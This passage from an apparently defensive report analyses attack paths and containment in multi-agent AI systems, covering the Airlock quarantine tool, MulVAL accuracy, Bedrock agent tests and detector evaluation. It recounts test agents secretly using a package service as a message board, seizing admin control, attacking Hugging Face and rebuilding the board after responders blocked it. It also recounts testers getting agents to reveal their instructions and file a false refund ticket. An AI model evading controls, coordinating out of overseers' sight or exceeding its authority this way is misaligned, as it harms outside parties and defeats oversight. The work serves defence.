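Responses aimed only at the source usually failed because other agents had already used its output. The controls in existing frameworks had the same problem. Under A2A, Google's protocol for agents to work together, cancelling the faulty agent gave a clean result in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything gave a clean result in all 42 but saved none of the work at risk.

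Most of the improvement seems to come from tracing. The fifth response in the table, which traces the fault but calculates no cut, did nearly as well as the selective cut. A simpler version of the cut, which picks one switch at a time, also kept a median of 100%. In Zhan and colleagues' 48 paired runs of full quarantine and the selective cut, the difference in work kept was only 4.3 percentage points and could be chance. The cut had a clear advantage when contaminated agents kept starting new tasks and taking actions outside the plan. In ten such runs, it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

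The deadline rule made little difference at normal speeds. When control messages were delayed by four seconds, the cut without the rule let a bad action through in one of 12 runs, while the cut with it let none through.

The calculation also relied on poor estimates of disruption. Airlock estimated the disruption from revoking a permission mainly from the work an agent was doing at that moment, so revoking an idle agent's permission seemed to cause almost none, even if later tasks depended on it. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with the computing work actually lost. Basing them on expected future work raised the correlation to 0.7 in a later check. The company in the example could make the same mistake if it set K's disruption estimate on a day without releases.

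### What Airlock takes for granted

In these comparisons, the alert always identified the true source of the fault. Zhan and colleagues also tried alerts that identified only a symptom, such as a bad report downstream. Starting from the symptom was enough in 27 of 36 runs. It failed in all nine runs of one workflow, in which the source had also fed other branches. Airlock's own detectors for agents that exceed their authority or run too long caught 35 of 36 such faults. That result is not evidence that they would notice a harmful note that B had permission to write.

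Airlock also assumes *complete mediation*, meaning that every message and action it needs to control passes through its supervising programs. If B and K could both write to a shared folder outside the system, the provenance graph would have a gap and the proof would no longer apply. The supervising programs and their logs must be trustworthy too.

Even complete records can mislead, because they show what an agent received but not whether it influenced the agent. In a trial with three coding assistants, Airlock marked 11 of 22 messages on a shared board as contaminated because of three readings of an out-of-date document. It also marked agents that opened the document to repair it, so someone would need a way to declare the repaired version clean.

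The number of agents is another limit. With 63 agents, logs reached the central controller up to a minute and a half late. Airlock failed to confirm containment in any of 22 runs, and bad actions occurred after the alert in 21 of them. It did correctly report that it had not contained the fault, and it lifted none of its blocks early. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three machines.

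Finally, they assume that faulty agents don't adapt to get around the controls. This may hold for an injected instruction if the attacker knows nothing about Airlock, but it may not hold for a capable agent looking for a way past an obstacle.

### When agents replace a channel that someone has removed

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. But they all installed software through the same service, and in May some had begun leaving notes for each other there.

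The technical report from OpenAI describes several chances to stop this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found a different way to leave messages in the service and started a new board.

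METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked from records that OpenAI supplied and didn't check OpenAI's account of the earlier events.

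OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents still needed to install software, and the service didn't hide one user's activity from another. According to METR, an agent could post on the new board with only the minimal permissions it needed to install a package. The agents therefore stayed connected after the repair. The responders hadn't set out to cut that connection, and OpenAI reports that the people leading the incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. Giving each agent a separate copy of the service would have removed this channel, though perhaps not all the others.

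The company in the example could make a similar mistake with path 5. Disabling the notes store costs only 1 and removes the path from the diagram, but B and K might also share a code repository or task list that isn't in the diagram. Revoking K's permission to deploy blocks all those routes at once, provided K can't get another credential. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so partly with credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet.

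## Why an inferred attack path can be wrong

Every choice so far of what to disable in the example estate depends on its ten arrows being right, but some of them may be guesses. An *inferred edge* is a step deduced from configuration or rules, while a *confirmed edge* is a step shown to work in the system concerned. The graph may include an inferred edge that doesn't exist or omit an edge that does, and either mistake can change which component the company should protect.

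### One arrow too many or too few

Suppose coding agent K has permission to read the notes store S, but the program that prepares K's work never passes K the notes. The arrow S→K is then a *false edge*, and path 5 doesn't exist. Planner O lies on all four remaining paths, so disabling O alone protects both targets. A company that trusted the graph might also have disabled S, B or K, losing 1, 3 or 4 units of work a day for no added protection.

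The same false edge, S→K, can also leave the company less safe. On the original graph, K is the best single component to disable, because an attacker could then reach only the customer records (harm 6). Without S→K, disabling O would leave nothing within reach. If the company could disable only one component, it would choose K based on the original graph and leave the records exposed unnecessarily. It should check S→K before acting. Checking B→O is less important, because K would still be the best single choice if that edge were false.

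A *missing edge* is a real connection that the graph leaves out. Suppose mail agent A still holds an old, unrecorded credential that lets it start jobs in K. An attacker can then go from email through A and K to production deployment. This route bypasses the cuts {O, S} and {O, B}, but {A, B}, {O, K} and {F, K} still block it. The table lists three other plausible omissions.

| Unrecorded arrow | {A, B} | {F, K} | {O, K} | {O, B} | {O, S} |
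|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→K (an old credential) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| web→K (K looks up documentation online) | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| email→F (F reads customers' replies) | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B→T1 (B can query the customer records) | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Each of the five cuts fails under at least one of the four omissions. {A, B} is the least disruptive, at 5 units a day, but it fails if another agent reads outside text. {F, K} causes 9 units of disruption and fails under only one omission, so it may be worth the extra disruption if the company doubts its records. {O, S} causes 11 units and fails under all four. A control at the target is less sensitive to omissions. If the deployment service and the customer database both refused any request that a person hadn't approved, none of the four unrecorded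 arrows would help an attacker who couldn't fool that person.

### MulVAL's predictions against two teams of attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested how common such errors are by comparing MulVAL's predictions with what attackers achieved. They monitored 199 machines belonging to eight invented organisations on a test network, where scripts imitated office workers and opened every attachment. A commercial scanner listed the machines' vulnerabilities, and MulVAL calculated which machines an outsider could fully control. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the network for 48 hours with publicly available tools.

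| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise and only 8% of those it had classed as possible to compromise. A defender who protected the 80 machines in the "possible" group would have covered 6 of the 40 that the attackers compromised. Protecting 80 machines chosen at random would have covered about 16.

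All 34 surprises involved vulnerabilities that the scanner hadn't reported. But when Sommestad and Sandström added those vulnerabilities by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 of the 34. For the other 27, it predicted that an attacker could run programs on the machine but not fully control it, because under its rules an attack over the network never gives full control straight away. After they corrected this rule too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes. With only the missing vulnerabilities added, it also predicted all 40 under a looser standard, which counted a machine as "possible" if an attacker could run programs on it with any level of privilege. But the vast majority of the machines that weren't compromised also met that standard, so it was little help in deciding what to protect.

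The 74 machines that the teams failed to compromise are weaker evidence against MulVAL. The teams had only two days and rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's paths, so another team might have compromised some of those machines. Stevanovic and Wachter are similarly cautious about surplus paths, warning that restricting a graph to the known solution could stop a tester from finding another attack that works.

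This was a single exercise, held in 2012 with outdated software, so its error rates don't apply to current tools. It also involved no AI agents, but the faults it exposed could well be worse in a system of AI agents. A scanner can look up the known weaknesses in a version of Windows, but nobody has a complete list of the texts that would mislead K.

Such a test is difficult to repeat. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents software for simulating attacks on a graph but does not evaluate the software's predictions. A fair comparison would need an automated attacker that behaves the same way in the simulator and on the test network, and reproducing one takes substantial work. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) instead builds the graph from intrusion alerts, noting that defenders often lack the network and vulnerability data that other methods need. But a graph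 built from alerts can't include a step that triggered no alert.

### Edges that depend on a setting

Some edges exist only while a particular setting is on or off. In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tested Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building groups of AI agents. The testers used Amazon's demonstration application for managing energy use, in which a supervising agent gives work to three specialists. Posing as ordinary chat users, they got the specialists to describe their instructions and tools, then got the solar-panel specialist to open a false support ticket requesting a refund.

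The testers had not enabled Bedrock's guardrails or the step that checks requests before the agents see them. Turning on the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack they had demonstrated. Whether an attacker could reach the specialist's tool through the supervisor therefore depended on the guardrail setting, even though the agents and their connections stayed the same. A logical attack graph would include "guardrail off" as another precondition of the attack step. The tests covered only Unit 42's own accounts, so they don't show how many companies leave the guardrail off. They also don't show whether an attack written to evade the guardrail would succeed.

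Another Bedrock setting changes which paths exist in the graph. In one mode, every request goes to the supervisor, so the supervisor is a dominator of everything the specialists can reach. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist. If a company had put all its checks on the supervisor and someone switched to the second mode to get faster answers, those simple requests would skip the checks.

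A *stale edge* was right when someone drew it but no longer is. A credential may have expired, or the company may have moved an agent to a new model. The opposite error, where the graph shows a path as closed after it has reopened, is more dangerous. This can happen when an administrator turns off a guardrail because it blocks too many legitimate requests. Each conditional edge therefore needs a date and a record of the setting it relies on, so that someone rechecks the edge when the setting changes.

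### Why small doubts add up

Each path in the example has four edges. If each edge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. All ten arrows in the graph are right only about 35% of the time. (These figures concern whether the connections exist. An injection can still fail on a connection that does.)

The claim that an attacker can reach a target can be more likely to be right than a claim about one path to it. Under the same assumption, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the three paths to production deployment is right, and a 78% chance that at least one of the two paths to the customer records is right. Confirming some edges would change these chances more than confirming others. Confirming K→T2, which all three deployment paths use, would raise the 86% to 95%. Confirming B→S would raise it by less than one percentage point,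 because the other two paths don't need the notes.

The assumption that attack routes succeed or fail independently is doubtful. Suppose an attacker can get in through email or through a web page, and each route succeeds 10% of the time. If the routes are independent, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. But if the agents reading the email and the web page run on the same model, and both attacks exploit the same weakness in it, the attacks succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 10%.

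Assuming independence can overstate how much a second route helps an attacker, but it can also make a long path look safer than it is. The one-in-eight chance for path 1 is based on the assumption that its three influence edges work independently. If A, O and F share a weakness, any text that misleads A may also mislead the other two, and the chance could be as high as one in two.

Defences can also fail together. If two layers of protection each fail 10% of the time, both fail at once 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they rely on the same filter. Matsuoka makes this point about populations of agents, which may all have installed the same flawed add-on. In Sommestad and Sandström's exercise, a single Windows vulnerability that the scanner missed accounted for 24 of the 40 machines the attackers compromised.

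A company rarely knows exactly how much the edges depend on each other, but it can list which ones share a model, filter or credential and calculate the result twice, once treating those edges as fully dependent and once as independent. If the results are 10% and 19% and the company would make the same decision at either figure, it doesn't need a more exact estimate.

### When each step has been shown separately

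Evidence that each step of an attack path works makes the path feasible, but it doesn't show that the whole path has ever occurred, or that each step is as likely to succeed when combined with the others. Researchers have concluded that the Order 66 attack is credible because each of its steps has been shown to work. Matsuoka, who found no documented case of the whole path, only partly agrees.

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step:

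| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A controlled experiment in which researchers built the attack |
| B | Security-relevant behaviour in an unmodified real system, without proof of malicious intent |
| C | A confirmed malicious product or real compromise |
| D | A hypothesis that nobody has demonstrated |

A full path qualifies for level C only if a single real case covers all its defining steps. If an attacker poisons an agent's memory at one company and another company loses data through an over-privileged agent, the two incidents don't confirm an attack that uses both.

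Multiplying success rates from separate experiments can give a figure that is too high or too low. One of the ten tool chains that Zhao and colleagues tested never leaked data in ten attempts. Combining steps can also help the attacker. Lupinacci and colleagues found that more models obeyed a harmful command when it came from another agent than when it appeared in a document.

The rule is more useful for describing evidence than for deciding when to act. A company that waits for a documented case of the full Order 66 attack before protecting itself might become the first documented victim. The attack's feasibility justifies inexpensive protection, such as backups that agents can't delete, but not a numerical estimate of its probability.

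### AgentSecGraph: candidates instead of verdicts

An analysis tool can separate possible steps from proven ones from the start. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which searches agents' source code for sensitive operations such as running a command, writing a file or calling an outside tool. It treats each operation as a candidate for further study, then looks for evidence that text from an agent could influence the operation, and for *guards*, such as a list of permitted commands.

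Cui illustrates the difference with three tools that each run a command. The first runs whatever the agent supplies. The second replaces the agent's input with a fixed command, so the agent has no influence over what runs. The third checks the agent's input against a list before running it. A search that looks only for command execution would flag all three in the same way.

AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidates in 67 open-source agent projects. It found evidence of a link from an agent's input for 41% of them and a possible guard for 13%. These figures don't measure how many candidates are vulnerable, because a link may be harmless and a guard may not work.

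Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability. Another was still awaiting disclosure to the developers, and existing protections or limits on use kept the other 20 from being vulnerabilities. A step in an attack path can therefore work without justifying alarm. The 22 cases weren't a random sample, so one in 22 isn't the tool's precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). Cui doesn't report precision or the share of real problems the tool found. The study had set aside 344 operations to measure how many the tool would find, but independent reviewers hadn't finished labelling them.

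The graphs preserved 41 of 45 relevant facts (91.1%) in nine selected cases, compared with 9 of 45 for a list of sensitive operations alone. Preserving these facts is useful for a reviewer. But although 91.1% might look like an accuracy figure, it is little evidence of whether the tool would find a new attack.

The results also show where edges are likely to be missing. AgentSecGraph found a link from an agent's input for 84% of file-writing operations, but for only 11% of calls to outside tools and 2% of browser actions. Cui attributes these differences to the analysis rules and coding styles, not to differences in risk. Many attacks on agents do their damage through calls to outside tools, so finding no link there is weak evidence of safety. The software also recovered no information about privileges, which an analyst would need to determine what a credential allows.

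A new version of a scanner can produce a different graph even when the system hasn't changed. When Cui ran a newer version of the scanner on the same code from five projects, the number of candidates fell from 531 to 508. A company that compares this month's graph with last month's therefore needs to know whether its systems changed or only the scanner did.

### A detector that learned the tasks

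Evidence that an attack has begun can be misleading too. *MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026) tested software that examines an agent's tool calls after a session and classifies the session as normal or attacked. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks.

Researchers commonly split the sessions at random, train a detector on one part and test it on the other. Sessions from the same task then appear in both parts. Since different tasks use different tools, the detector can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. To prevent this, Zavrak kept all the sessions from each task on the same side of the split.

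The results use AUROC, the chance that the detector gives an attacked session a higher score than a normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| What the detector could see | Random split | Separate tasks | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and other metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| Content of calls and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

Almost two-thirds of the apparent advantage over guessing disappeared with metadata alone. A company that relied on the first result would have put far too much trust in an alert about an unfamiliar task. ATAG's case studies had a related weakness, because its developers tested it on the attacks they had written its rules for.

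Even with the tasks separated, a detector that reads content may partly be recognising one model's writing rather than the attacks, because the normal sessions came from eight language models but all the attacks targeted one of them. Zavrak found that the model couldn't be identified from metadata, but couldn't rule out that it could be identified from content.

Attacks also made up about 86% of sessions in the dataset, far more than they would in most companies. The detector with the highest AUROC caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. If one session in a thousand were an attack, only about 1.3% of the detector's alarms would be real. Such an alarm is a reason to check an agent's logs, but it would rarely justify shutting the agent down.

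*The MAL Simulator* found higher false alarm rates for certain attack steps and for machines in the user section when it checked its assumption that every step in a network produces false alarms at the same rate. An alert from one of those steps or machines is therefore weaker evidence for an attack path than the same kind of alert elsewhere.

### Safe ways to confirm an edge

Cui distinguishes four levels of evidence, which also describe a sensible order for testing an edge such as S→K:

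1. Read the code and configuration. If the program that prepares K's work never includes notes from S, the edge is false and no attack test is needed.
2. Replace the dangerous function with a dummy that only records requests. If K asks to deploy a package named in a test note, the log will contain the request, but nothing will change.
3. Run K in an isolated copy of the system, where it can carry out the action and the team can discard the result.
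4. Run the same test with and without a defence, as Unit 42 did with the guardrail, to find out whether the defence makes the difference.

The test content should be harmless as well. Zhao and colleagues used fake secrets and recognisable markers when they checked what MCP tools could do. The example company could make a test copy of S and add a note containing an instruction to write a made-up word in a log. If the note appears in K's context, K reads the notes. If the word also appears in the log, K follows instructions in them. An attack that relies on planted instructions needs K to do both.

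*HAVE* (2026) describes a way to test whether a known weakness in an ordinary machine is exploitable in practice. The software runs exploits from a library that its developers have already validated, and measures whether the machine's actual settings stop them. A scanner that only matches version numbers would miss the effect of those settings.

One successful test shows that an edge can work under the tested conditions. One failed injection isn't enough to rule an edge out, and the most convincing evidence against it is a structural barrier, such as a database that rejects F's credential.

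Each check takes time, so the order matters. *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test* (2023) looks for the order that needs the fewest checks on average to prove either that a path exists or that every path is blocked. In its small example, an attacker can reach the target directly through edge *a* or in two steps through *b* and *c*, and each edge has a 50% chance of existing. The best strategy checks *a* first. If *a* exists, the question is settled. Otherwise, the next check is *b*, and *c* needs checking only if *b* exists. The average number of checks is

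1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75

Starting with *b* would take at least 2.25 checks on average. The method assumes that the edges are independent, but edges that share a model or a credential may not be. Even without calculating probabilities, the company should check K→T2 early if it wants to know whether a stranger can reach production deployment, because a single negative result would rule out all three known paths.

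### Acting before the evidence is complete

While the company checks path 5, an attacker may use it. If the company restricts K at once, it may disrupt useful work because of a path that doesn't exist. A simple rule compares the two costs. The company should act before the check is finished if

p × q × H > C

where p is the chance that the path works, q is the chance that someone would use it before the check is finished, H is the cost of the resulting harm, and C is the cost of containment during the check. H and C must be in the same units, and the rule assumes that the containment works.

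Suppose a bad deployment would take 400 hours to repair, the check takes a day, and there is a 10% chance that K would act on the note that day if the path works. With the earlier estimate of p = 0.5, waiting for the check adds an expected 0.5 × 0.1 × 400 = 20 hours of repair work. Withholding B's notes from K would lose the company about an hour, so it should do that immediately. Pausing K altogether might lose 30 hours, which is more than the expected loss from waiting. The same evidence can therefore justify a narrow, easily reversed restriction and still be too weak for a broad one. Under these assumptions, withholding the notes is worthwhile if p is above 2.5%, whereas pausing K is worthwhile only if p is above 75%.

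The least certain number is often q. If K is about to prepare a release, the company may have minutes instead of a day, and q may be close to 1. A person can then block more than necessary at first, as Airlock does. For example, they could withdraw K's permission to deploy for an hour while someone reads the logs.

A missing edge makes containment less valuable because the attacker may have another route. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that B and K share some other store, it should reduce the expected benefit of withholding the notes by about 30%. The benefit then falls from 20 hours to 14, still far more than the time lost by withholding them.

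The comparison also has to cover every path that a containment blocks. MulVAL produced almost 500,000 paths in Sommestad and Sandström's exercise, too many for any team to judge one by one. Withdrawing K's permission to deploy blocks all three known paths to production deployment, so what matters is the chance that at least one of them is real. If each edge has a 90% chance of being right, that chance is 86%, even though it is only 66% for each path alone.
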